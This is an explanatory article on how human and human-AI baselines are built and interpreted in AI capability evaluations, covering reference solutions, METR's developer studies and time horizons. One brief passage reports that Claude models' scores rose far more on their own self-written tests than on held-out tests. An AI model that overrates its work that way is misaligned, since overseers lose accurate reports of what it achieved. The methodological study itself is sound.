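# Human-AI baselines in AI capability evaluations: building reference solutions with coding agents and interpreting a pass

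## What a baseline does in a capability evaluation

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Evaluators give the model a task, score its output, and often compare that score with a baseline. A baseline is a score that people or an existing method reached on the same task, together with the conditions under which they reached it. Claims that a model has "human-level" or "superhuman" skill at programming, biology or research rest on such comparisons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) observed in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that several leading AI companies publish evaluation results alongside new models and cite them to support claims about how risky those models are.

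Skilled people now do much of their work, especially programming, with AI tools, and some evaluators let them use those tools to set the baseline. The result is a human-AI baseline, set either by people working with AI or by AI tools under human direction. Evaluators then compare the model being tested with a person using another model, or sometimes with a person using the same model.

### A forecasting task and its score

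Take a harmless task: write a program that forecasts a region's electricity demand for every hour of the next day. The evaluators hand over four years of demand and weather records and keep a fifth year to themselves. They score each program by the share of hours in that fifth year for which its forecast lands within 2% of the actual demand. A model writes a program, and the program scores 0.68. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

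A score of 0.68 alone doesn't show whether a model's program for forecasting electricity demand is any good. Suppose a one-line rule that copies the demand from the same hour a week earlier scores 0.56, and an experienced engineer's program scores 0.71. Then the model's program has closed most of the gap between the two. But on a grid where demand hardly changes from week to week, the copying rule might score 0.66, and a program that scored 0.68 would hardly be worth running.

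The engineer's program is a reference solution, a working answer to the task whose score serves as a baseline. The model under test is the one whose ability the evaluators want to measure. The fifth year of records is the held-out test, meaning data or checks that evaluators use for the final score and hide from whoever builds the solution. Hiding it matters because builders overrate their work when they mark it themselves. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) asked language models to build AI agents for business tasks such as checking invoices, and to write their own tests along the way. In 13 builds by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, scores rose by an average of 16.9 points on the self-written tests and 3.2 points on the held-out test.

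A language model by itself only produces text, so to write the forecasting program it usually works as a coding agent, using tools such as a command line to write code, run it, read the errors and revise repeatedly. The harness is the software around the model that supplies those tools, along with instructions, memory and limits. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together, and the *AppSci-Bench* results support this. When the instructions in both harnesses told it to improve its work against its own tests, Claude Opus 5 scored 59.1% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, and 44.7% in the harness that Srivastava and colleagues built. Without those instructions, it scored lower in Claude Code (51.7%) than in the other harness (55.7%). A score for "Claude Opus 5" is therefore incomplete if the harness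 isn't named.

Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get the best performance out of a model, for instance through better prompts, tools or more attempts. People need it too, because evaluators who spend weeks tuning a model's prompts and then compare it with an unmotivated contractor are mostly measuring the difference in effort. For *TasteVal*, a benchmark of how well models design and interpret experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) paid human experts to read up on the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before seeing the task. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used attempts by baseliners, the people recruited to attempt a task and so set its baseline. These baseliners earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than the others.

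### Three jobs for a reference solution

A reference solution can prove that the task is solvable, set the scale for scores, or set the threshold a model must reach to pass. These uses require different qualities in a solution, though evaluators are tempted to use one program for all three.

One working answer, produced by anyone and by any means, is enough to prove that a task can be solved. Anthropic recommends having one for every task, because it also shows that the graders (the code or models that assign the score) accept a correct result. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, found a task that asks for a script without saying where the tests will look for it, so an agent can write a correct script and still fail. When a strong current model fails all of a hundred attempts at a task, Anthropic advises suspecting a broken task before an incapable model.

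Fixing the scale requires at least one more score. Jaffe and Sherburn use a naive baseline, which is a deliberately weak submission that they made by hand, and an expert baseline. They rescale every raw score $y$ so that the naive baseline sits at 0 and the expert baseline at 1:

$$s = \frac{y - y_{\text{naive}}}{y_{\text{expert}} - y_{\text{naive}}}$$

In the electricity example, the copying rule scores 0.56 and the engineer 0.71, so the model's 0.68 becomes 0.12/0.15, or 0.8, on this scale. On the steadier grid, where the copying rule scores 0.66 and the engineer still scores 0.71, the same 0.68 becomes 0.02/0.05, or 0.4. If the evaluators use the original grid but hire a better engineer, whose program scores 0.80, the model drops to 0.5 with the same program. A score of 1 means the model matched one particular expert, and models can score higher. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks on which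 the best achievable score is far above what their experts reached.

A scale can also work without a fixed solution. Luo, Du and colleagues (2026, *AgentDS Technical Report*) ran a data science competition that included two demand-forecasting problems, and scored each entrant by rank. An entrant in place $r$ among $n$ gets $(n + 1 - r)/n$, so the winner gets 1 and the last entrant gets $1/n$. This makes it easy to combine problems that use different error measures, but each score depends on who else entered. The fifth of ten entrants gets 0.6, and if ten weaker entrants join, the same work gets 0.8.

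Setting the pass mark is the most demanding use of a baseline, because the baseline then determines whether a model passes or fails. *GSO* (2025), a benchmark in which models try to make existing software run faster, bases its mark on a change that a human developer made to the same code. A model counts as matching the developer, and passes, if its own change achieves at least 95% of the developer's speedup. Kwa and colleagues needed a mark for a group of machine learning research tasks with no natural point of completion, so they used the average score of people who had worked on the tasks for seven to nine hours.

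A solution can show that a task is doable without being a good standard for human performance. Suppose the person who wrote the electricity task spends an afternoon on a simple regression that produces a forecast for every hour in the right format and scores 0.60. This shows that the task works. But if the evaluators adopt 0.60 as the human baseline, a model that scores 0.61 will count as having beaten a human, even though any forecasting engineer with a week to spare would have done much better. Kwa and colleagues had people complete every task at least once to confirm that it was doable, but left those attempts out of the baseline figures because many came from in-house staff or followed a different procedure.

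A baseline can also be too demanding for the comparison being made. For *CaP-X* (2026), a benchmark in which models write code to control robots, seven of the researchers wrote the human reference code and refined it over many rounds until it succeeded in 88.5% of trials on average. They treat that figure as close to the most an engineer can get from code that a robot runs without further correction, and they say it does not represent a single human attempt. The figure is a sensible upper end for a scale, but it would be an unfair test of whether a model codes as well as a typical robotics engineer, whose first attempt would presumably fall short of it too.

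### Who does the work, and with what

Baselines also differ in how much AI went into them. A human-only baseline comes from people who were not allowed to use AI. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark, recruited biologists with doctorates or equivalent industry experience, gave them up to five hours per task, paid them $200 for each task they finished, and told them not to use AI. The evaluators checked compliance by reviewing screenshots from the freelancing platform Upwork and comparing submissions with AI-written answers. Kwa and colleagues also screened out attempts in which people had used forbidden AI tools. Such baselines show most clearly how a model compares with unaided people, but people willing to work without AI are becoming hard to recruit.

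Human-AI baselines vary in how they divide the work between people and AI. Srivastava and colleagues had two people attempt each task with access to Claude Code and a soft limit of four hours. *TasteVal* divided the work much more strictly. Its human experts decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, without AI help, while a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran all the code. Each model under test instructed the same coding agent, under the same limits on computing time. The human baseline therefore included AI-written code but no AI help with the one skill Jaffe and Sherburn wanted to measure. That separation is harder to arrange for the electricity task, where people choose the method as they write the program.

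An agent-only baseline comes from an AI agent that receives the task and no further human help. Luo and colleagues' study included both an agent-only baseline and a human-AI one. Its 29 competing teams could use any AI tools, and after the competition closed, the researchers ran several AI systems on the same problems without intervention. Claude Code would have placed tenth, which Luo and colleagues take as evidence that people working with AI outperform AI alone. The best teams did outperform the agents, but the teams had ten days and the agents had ten minutes per problem, so the gap reflects time as well as human expertise. The competition also did not assign any teams to work without AI, so it cannot measure uplift, which is how much the tools added to what those people would have achieved with their previous methods.

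### One answer or many people's answers

"Human baseline" can mean either a sample of attempts by many people or a single reference solution. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for tracking how close AI systems are to general human ability, calls for a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who do the same tasks as the AI system with the same instructions and tools. An evaluator can use such a sample to state what share of adults a model outperforms. A single reference solution shows only that somebody reached a particular result with some amount of effort, so an evaluator can't use it to state such a share.

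The people in a baseline have to fit the claim being tested, so a larger sample is not automatically better. A utility company that wants to know whether a model can replace its forecasting contractor learns more by comparing the model with three good contractors than with a large representative sample of adults. Most adults cannot write a forecasting program, so almost any program that runs would look very good by comparison.

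Most published baselines for long technical tasks use only a few human solutions because expert time is expensive, so luck strongly affects the result. On one *AppSci-Bench* task, building a system to turn recorded customer calls into structured records, the two human participants scored 0.45 and 0.74, and the model's builds averaged 0.64. Had the evaluators recruited only one of these people, they would have reported either a clear win or a clear loss for the model. Srivastava and colleagues therefore describe each human attempt as a point of comparison, not a gold standard. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited at least two experts per task and kept the best attempt. This protects against one expert doing unusually badly, but it makes the baseline depend on the number of experts, because each extra attempt can only raise the best score or leave it unchanged.

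### How well evaluators document their baselines

Many evaluations have no human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, found that 146 papers presented one and 305 did not. *Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025), an International Conference on Machine Learning paper, reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that their methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure the difference between people and models robustly. It criticizes "super-human" claims in particular, because they depend on that comparison. One recurring fault, which McCaslin and colleagues cite from Wei and Paskov's work, is claiming that a model scores "above human average" without clearly defining how expert the humans were.

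Wei and colleagues drew up a checklist from research on measurement theory and AI evaluation, and used it to judge the 115 baselines. It sets standards of rigour for each stage of a baseline, from the design through the work with participants to the published report. Evaluators can use it to plan a baseline, and readers can use it to judge a finished study.

McCaslin and colleagues offer a separate standard for chemical and biological evaluations that covers only reporting. For a human baseline, evaluators should report who the participants were, how they were recruited, what they scored, how their test differed from the model's, and how their performance was elicited. If there is no human baseline, evaluators should explain why and provide another point of comparison. Most of this applies unchanged to the electricity task. The engineer's score of 0.71 becomes a usable baseline once a reader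 also knows the engineer's experience, the hours allowed, the number of attempts behind the figure, and which AI tools the engineer had open.

It is easy to miss whether participants in a baseline could use AI. Srivastava and colleagues remark that non-AI baselines are rare, and they call theirs a human baseline. The same paragraph discloses that participants could use Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. The model they were compared with was also Claude Opus 4.8. Someone who reads only the phrase "human baseline" in a summary will picture people working unaided.

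## Why baselines set without AI are becoming unrepresentative

Evaluators could avoid that confusion by keeping AI away from the human participants, as *ABC-Bench* did with its biologists. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, set the same rule for the programmers it paid to attempt its software tasks. These baseliners could search the web and use their usual editors, but not ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot or any other AI tool. Kwa and colleagues at METR checked recordings of the baseliners' screens and audio for cheating.

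Requiring people to work without AI was easy when few programmers depended on it, but it now causes three problems. The people who still agree to work unassisted are unusual. Their unassisted skill may have changed since they started using AI tools. And most programmers already work with the help of an older model, so a new model would no longer be replacing unassisted work.

### Who still agrees to work without AI

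The best evidence on recruitment comes from two studies that METR ran to measure how much AI speeds programmers up. The earlier one, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

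Becker and colleagues defined the effect of AI as the relative change in completion time:

$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI disallowed}]} - 1$$

A negative $S$ means that AI saved time. Over 246 tasks, the estimate of $S$ was +19% (confidence interval +2% to +39%), so developers took longer when they could use AI. They had forecast a 24% time saving, and after the study they still believed AI had saved them 20%.

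So banning AI would not have slowed down a baseline by these developers. Becker and colleagues warn against generalizing the result, since these were large, mature projects with strict standards, and the developers knew the code very well. The tools also dated from early 2025. The study matters for recruitment because experienced developers were still willing to work without AI on about half their tasks, chosen at random.

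That willingness had shrunk by the time of METR's (2026) follow-up, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. The follow-up covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the original study. METR estimated a change of -18% for the returning developers (interval -38% to +9%) and -4% for the new ones (interval -15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so the raw data are compatible with no speedup in either group. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless describes the data as suggesting "material acceleration". The estimates alone don't support that, but METR also bases its belief in a speedup on conversations with participants.

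METR distrusts these estimates mainly because some work never entered the study. Of the developers it surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR also heard from more developers who were unwilling to do half their work without AI.

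Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would cut the time by 10% on six of them and by 60% on the other four. The average saving is 30%, but if the developer withholds those four from the study, researchers will measure only 10%. A reanalysis by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, gives a rough idea of how much the real study may have missed. TFD found a 6% speedup across the whole sample, and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour. Assuming that half the tasks and developers were missing and that AI would have helped them unusually well, TFD estimated a speedup of about 20%. TFD deliberately chose values that favour a large speedup, and no calculation of this kind can recover tasks that nobody recorded.

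In a capability evaluation, the evaluators usually set the tasks, so baseliners can't withhold any in advance. Reluctance to work without AI would instead lead people to decline the job or give up partway. Whether this raises or lowers the baseline is hard to know, because the people who stay might be experts who hardly need AI or people who never learned to use it well.

Lower pay may also explain developers' reluctance to work without AI. METR cut its rate from $150 to $50 an hour between the studies. It thinks developers' higher expectations of AI were the main cause, but accepts that the lower rate probably contributed. The two studies can't separate these causes, because pay fell while the tools improved. METR could test the effect of pay by randomly assigning developers different rates over the same period. If pay explains most of the reluctance, evaluators can still get a human-only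 baseline by paying more. METR is considering higher rates, along with shorter, more intensive experiments.

### Whether programmers have become slower without AI

Engineers may also have become slower at working without AI, which higher pay would not fix. Advocates of "cyborg evals", which would compare people assisted by different models, argue that engineers now depend on AI so heavily that they would be much slower without it than engineers were in 2024. They give the hypothetical example of a task that took people 8 hours without AI in 2024 and takes them 20 hours without it today.

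If something like this has happened, it would distort METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. If a model succeeds half the time on the task in the example, its horizon is 8 hours by the 2024 timing and 20 hours by the later timing, so it looks two and a half times as capable because people got slower. Horizons would also seem to grow faster than they did if METR kept its old times for short tasks and added long tasks timed by today's engineers.

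Most of the evidence on skill loss concerns learners. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who had asked for it did worse after the researchers took it away. Participants chose whether to ask, so part of that gap may exist because weaker solvers asked more. The experiment was also short and used a simulated assistant, so it is a poor guide to how two years of using coding agents affects a professional's skills.

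*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice looked more like AI use improved more slowly, except for those linked to the rosters of two elite programming competitions. Among users who had started in the AI era and reached one of these competitions, those who shifted more towards that style of practice tended to do better in contests without AI. These are correlations, but they make a uniform decline in skill look unlikely. They also suggest that contest programmers are people who still work without AI. However, contest problems are very different from professional software work, and few of them would take anyone 8 hours.

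*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled learning experiments repeatedly find that people perform better with AI, but that their ability without it afterwards is unchanged or lower. The paper states that this does not prove skills are eroding at scale. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of programming by instructing AI, counts at least three empirical studies of skill atrophy, two of them from AI vendors, which would benefit commercially from the opposite finding. The review also warns that companies that stop hiring junior developers will run short of senior ones in five to ten years. That would shrink the supply of expert baseliners even if current experts lost no skill.

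None of these studies timed the same experienced engineers without AI in both 2024 and 2026, which is the comparison needed to test the argument. The closest evidence comes from ten developers who took part in both of METR's studies, each of which barred them from using AI on some tasks. But they worked on different tasks each time, and developers in the later study were more selective about which tasks they submitted. It is plausible that heavy AI users have become slower at working without AI, but the size of the slowdown is unknown. An evaluator who hires baseliners today should at least find out how recently they last did comparable work without AI, because someone who is just out of practice may recover after a few days.

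### What a new model would replace

Even if programmers' unassisted skill has not changed, most no longer work without AI. For example, the engineer at the utility that needs a program to forecast electricity demand might take 40 hours to write it alone, but 16 hours with the coding agent the company already pays for. With a new model, the job might take 12 hours of the engineer's time. The new model would then save 28 hours compared with the unassisted baseline, but only 4 compared with the company's present practice. Both figures are correct, but only the 4-hour saving helps the company decide whether to buy the new model.

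People read time horizons as statements about replacing labour. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) explains that a horizon is the amount of human labour a model can replace with a 50% success rate, not the time it can work on its own. Once people routinely use AI to do that labour, hours measured without AI describe a way of working that few employers still pay for.

The size of the gap between assisted and unassisted work is now uncertain. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* covers an 11-week METR investigation of Anthropic, published in November 2026. Staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, they had reported about half that. These self-reports are not very trustworthy, since developers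 in the 2025 trial believed they had saved time when they had lost it. But even if the true figure were a quarter of what staff reported, an unassisted engineer would be a poor stand-in for one of these employees.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried to estimate how much time AI saves engineers by asking language models to judge how long each accepted contribution to OpenAI's public Codex repository would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By this measure, individual core contributors, of whom there were 41, delivered more than 24 hours' worth of work on 8% of the days they delivered any in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. Real comparisons have become so scarce that this analysis relies on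 language models' guesses about how long unassisted engineers would take.

Besides lacking AI assistance, baselines differ from ordinary work in how well people know the code. On problems in METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. METR's baseliners likewise came to each task without knowing the project. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore recommends thinking of a 2-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in 2 hours. A company whose engineers know their own code should expect the published human times to overstate how long those engineers would take, even without coding agents.

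### Human times run out on long tasks

METR places each task on its scale using the geometric mean of its successful baseline times, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. In the original suite, 286 of about 460 attempts at the main set of software tasks were usable successes. For 21 tasks without a successful baseline, METR estimated a time from information such as how long informal test runs had taken and how long people needed for similar tasks.

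Most of the longest tasks now rely on those estimates. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. People had been timed on 6 of the 14 long tasks in the old suite and 5 of the 31 in the new one. The share of long tasks with measured times therefore fell from 43% to 16%, just as the best models were starting to complete tasks of that length.

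Part of the reason is that long baselines are expensive, since one attempt can occupy a professional for several days. Another is that baseliners may lack the motivation to finish. According to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, METR has played down its data on how reliably people complete tasks because it gave them too little incentive to finish the long ones. A failed 20-hour attempt may therefore show only that the baseliner didn't think it was worth continuing.

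METR has since extended the scale again. In November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the additions as more open-ended work and tasks "estimated to take humans far longer" than the original ones. The count of 5 in 31 comes from the January suite, before this expansion.

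On still larger projects, evaluators may have no measured human completion time at all. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, models must rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing the original source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt one of them, a bioinformatics toolkit called gotree with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch believes a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours.

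Epoch presents this range as a belief, and the benchmark's later public page doesn't replace it with a measured time. Its estimate for the hardest programs is even less precise. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gave weeks to months in June, while the benchmark's page gives months. The estimate for gotree supports the claim that the model did far more than a day's work, because even the bottom of the range is two weeks, but it is too rough for a precise ratio between the model's speed and a person's. The model may also have seen gotree's public code during training, an advantage that an engineer starting from scratch wouldn't have.

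Estimates of how long a project would take without AI will probably get harder to make. Engineers base them on memories of similar projects done by hand, and fewer engineers will have done such projects recently.

### Restating a time horizon in assisted hours

An obvious remedy is to let baseliners use AI and time them that way. This changes what a horizon means, as the formula that Kwa and colleagues fit to the results makes clear:

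$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time a task takes a human, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $\sigma(0)$ is one half, so the model completes tasks of length $h$ half the time.

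Now suppose that AI halves the human time for every task, so that an 8-hour task takes 4 hours. The model under test hasn't changed, and it succeeds and fails on exactly the same tasks as before. To fit the same results, the horizon has to halve as well:

$$\log\frac{h}{2} - \log\frac{t}{2} = \log h - \log t$$

A model with a horizon of 8 hours in unassisted time has a horizon of 4 hours in assisted time. If readers compare the 4-hour figure with an older model's unassisted horizon of 5 hours, they will wrongly conclude that the newer model is worse.

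The conversion factor would also keep changing. If the best model's unassisted horizon doubled from 8 to 16 hours over the next year, while better tools raised baseliners' speedup from twofold to fourfold, the assisted horizon would stay at 4 hours (8/2 before, 16/4 after). A chart in assisted hours would be flat even though the model had learned to do tasks twice as long. The flat line would correctly show that the model had gained no ground on people with current tools, but it would be wrong to read it as a halt in AI progress.

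Evaluators also don't know the right factor to use. With the +19% from METR's 2025 trial, an 8-hour horizon becomes 9.5 hours. With the -18% that METR estimated for the returning developers, it becomes 6.6 hours, and the interval around that estimate gives a range of 5.0 to 8.7 hours. Using one factor for all tasks is also a simplification. If AI saves proportionally more time on long tasks than on short ones, the restated scale shrinks more at the top, and $\beta$ changes along with $h$.

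### When a fixed yardstick is worth keeping

The best reply to all these complaints is that an unassisted baseline does not change when new tools appear, so evaluators can place models from different years on one scale. In METR's January 2026 estimates, the time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for an early version of GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR later corrected a mistake in its fitting, so these figures are approximate, but the large increase is not in doubt. If baseliners had used each year's best tools, METR would have measured every model in a different unit.

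A fixed set of human baseline times can also be wrong and still show the rate of progress. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every time horizon is too long by that factor, and the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through METR's analysis. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between baseliners moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger baseliners had attempted the harder tasks. That bias could change the doubling time because the error would grow with task length. Skill loss would do the same if it affected only the newer, longer tasks.

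Difficulty for AI also does not rise steadily with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that it does, and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Researchers can map and correct such irregularities when the baseline is fixed, but this would be much harder if the human times changed with every release of a coding agent.

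An evaluator who wants to know how fast models are improving should keep the original human times, even as they become unrepresentative, because adding times from people who work differently would make the baseline less stable. A company deciding whether to adopt a model, or a government assessing what the model adds to tools people already have, needs a baseline from people with those tools and should expect to renew it as the tools change.

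The case for keeping baselines set without AI is weakest on the longest tasks, because few people were timed on them. METR warned on its results page in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite it had then. Evaluators have no stock of unassisted times for work of that length, so they must either estimate how long an engineer would need without AI or time people who work with AI.

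## Choosing the people, tools and limits

When people work with AI to set a baseline, their score depends on who they are, which tools they use, and how much time and computing they get. Evaluators should base these choices on the decision the result will inform, because "is the model as good as people?" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own comparison.

### One set of scores, four answers

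Suppose a new model, working alone, scores 0.73 on the electricity forecasting task. The utility's engineer scores 0.71 without AI, 0.75 with the coding agent the company already pays for, and 0.76 with the new model. (These scores are invented too.)

| Question | Comparison | Scores | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the model replace unassisted experts? | New model alone against people without AI | 0.73 and 0.71 | Yes |
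| Can it replace experts who use today's tools? | New model alone against people with current tools | 0.73 and 0.75 | No |
| Does it help people more than the last model did? | People with the new model against people with the old one | 0.76 and 0.75 | Slightly |
| Does a person still add anything to it? | People with the new model against the new model alone | 0.76 and 0.73 | Yes |

A developer who publishes only the comparison of 0.73 with 0.71 can truthfully claim better-than-expert forecasting. But a utility that replaces its engineer because of that claim will get worse forecasts, since the engineer was already scoring 0.75 with the old agent.

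Of these comparisons, only the one with unassisted experts needs people who work without AI. Whether a model can replace experts who use today's tools depends on the date and the tools available, so evaluators have to specify both.

To learn whether a new model helps people more than the last one, evaluators need people working with each. They can randomly assign each person or task to the old or the new model, much as METR's developer trials randomly allowed AI on some tasks and not on others. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, made a similar comparison among public users of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. They varied the model and harness behind it and asked users to rate the work out of five stars. The study covered 15,000 users and more than 36,000 sessions. Only about 5% of sessions got a rating, so the researchers trained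 a model to predict the missing ratings and used the real ones to correct its errors.

A stronger model raised user satisfaction by 6% to 8%, while changes to the harness shifted it by less than 3%. Benchmark scores predicted user preferences poorly. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks, yet users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the seven groups of tasks that Chen and colleagues examined. Satisfaction is easy to measure at this scale, but users can be happy with a program that has a bug they haven't found, so the utility would still need to score its engineers' forecasts on the held-out year.

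Whether a person still adds anything matters to any company that could let the agent work unattended. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, argue that a company should keep a human-AI workflow only if it beats both the person alone and the agent alone. They define two average gains:

$$\Delta_H = \mathbb{E}[T - Y_H], \qquad \Delta_A = \mathbb{E}[T - Y_A]$$

Here $T$ is the score that the person and agent reach together on a task, $Y_H$ is the score the person would have reached alone, and $Y_A$ is the agent's score alone. Each gain has to exceed a required improvement that the company chooses. In the invented example, the engineer with the new model gains 0.05 over the engineer alone and 0.03 over the model alone. If the utility thinks an engineer's salary is worth paying only for a gain of 0.04 over the model alone, it should let the model work alone, even though the two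 score highest together.

### What to write down about a baseline

Nine entries specify a baseline well enough for another team to repeat it. The table gives these entries for the utility, assuming the utility wants to know whether the new model can replace engineers who use today's tools.

| Entry | What the evaluators might write | Conditions to match |
|---|---|---|
| People and skill | Three forecasting engineers with at least five years' experience and six months' regular use of coding agents | Real practice |
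| Model version | The exact version the company uses now, the same for all three | Real practice |
| Harness | The company's coding agent with its usual settings | Real practice |
| Hours | Up to 16 working hours within one week, with a log of the hours used | Real practice |
| Computing budget | One graphics processor and $300 of model use | Model under test |
| Information access | Four years of records, a written brief and the open web | Model under test |
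| Feedback | The engineers' own tests on the four years, and no scores from the fifth | Model under test |
| Number of attempts | One final submission each, with all three scores published | Model under test |
| Incentives | The normal daily rate, plus a bonus that depends on the held-out score | Real practice |

Anything that reveals part of the answer, or gives extra chances at it, should be the same for the people and the model. Skill, tools, hours and pay should follow real practice, because the company wants to know what its engineers would have produced. Strict matching can remove what makes an engineer valuable, such as being able to call the control room about a factory that is about to close. But following practice leaves several differences between the engineers and the model, so if the engineers do better, nobody can tell whether the cause was their judgement, their tools or their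 16 hours.

If the utility instead wants to know what a person adds to the new model, both sides need the same model, harness and computing budget, so that the person is the main remaining difference.

**People and skill.** An assisted baseline depends on skill in the subject and skill in working with agents. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) observed 20 professionals who thought aloud while doing a realistic data analysis with an agent. Expertise had more effect on whether the result was valid and its maker could defend it than on whether it looked complete. Experts broke plans into parts, steered the agent and questioned its output, while novices pasted in what they had and accepted the output. An evaluator who only checks that a forecast exists and has the right format could therefore conclude that skill hardly matters. The study was small and covered only one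 task, so it can't be used to estimate how much an expert would raise a baseline's score.

**Model version and harness.** The phrase "with AI assistance" doesn't specify which model and harness people used. For *SciΠvot* (2026), a benchmark of research judgement, 13 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers read the records of projects they had never seen and chose between two plans for each. They got 182 of 248 cases right, and this 73.4% is the benchmark's human baseline. An AI assistant could explain the record and the differences between the plans. By default it ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex, the company's coding agent, but participants could also use assistants running Astra or Claude. The baseline therefore comes from people who had a choice of assistants, and a later team would need to know who used which one to repeat it.

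*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which proposes a way to test engineering agents, recommends comparing a human-led workflow, the same workflow with AI assistance, an agent that can run the same tools, and the new agent design under test. Where possible, all the agents should use the same underlying model and tools. The paper warns evaluators not to switch off ordinary features, such as automatic testing, in the older workflows to make the new design look better. For example, if an engineer's usual agent can search the company's code, the baseline should include that search.

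**Hours and computing budget.** Equal time limits don't give equal resources. In *TasteVal*, experts and models had the same 40 hours on a single H100, a graphics processor for data centres, within 120 elapsed hours. Including salaries, computing and model use, an expert run cost $9,123 on average, while a run by Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, cost $282. Jaffe and Sherburn think the models might score considerably higher if evaluators let them spend as much as the experts. A comparison at equal spending would be more useful to a company with a fixed budget, and one at equal hours to a company with a deadline.

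People and models also use different amounts of their allotted time. Srivastava and colleagues gave the agent three hours for each *AppSci-Bench* task, one hour less than people had, but Claude Opus 4.8 typically finished in about 13 minutes. A baseline report should give the time and money each side used as well as the limits. According to *Between Spark and Silicon*, it should also include the number of workers, tool licences, processor time, tokens (the units of text that models read and write) and human attention. An hour a senior engineer spends reviewing an agent's work is part of the resources used for the human-AI baseline, even if the engineer writes no code.

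**Information access.** In *AppSci-Bench*, a language model plays a business customer who describes the task broadly and gives details only when asked. When Srivastava and colleagues instead gave Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 the complete requirements at the start, scores rose by 6.8 to 19.8 points across all four comparisons. The researchers didn't test whether these gains exceed the normal variation between builds, but differences of this size could easily reverse a comparison with people. If the utility's engineers already know which holidays shut the local steelworks and the model has to find out, evaluators should either put the holidays in the brief or accept that they are measuring local knowledge as well as forecasting skill.

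Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of feedback by hiding the scoring method and all intermediate scores from the models on four of their tasks. They express a model's performance as a compute multiplier, which is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the computing time the model needed. Without feedback, the multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The experts had feedback throughout, so 0.54 does not mean that the model is half as good as an expert without feedback. Nobody knows how much worse the experts would have done without it.

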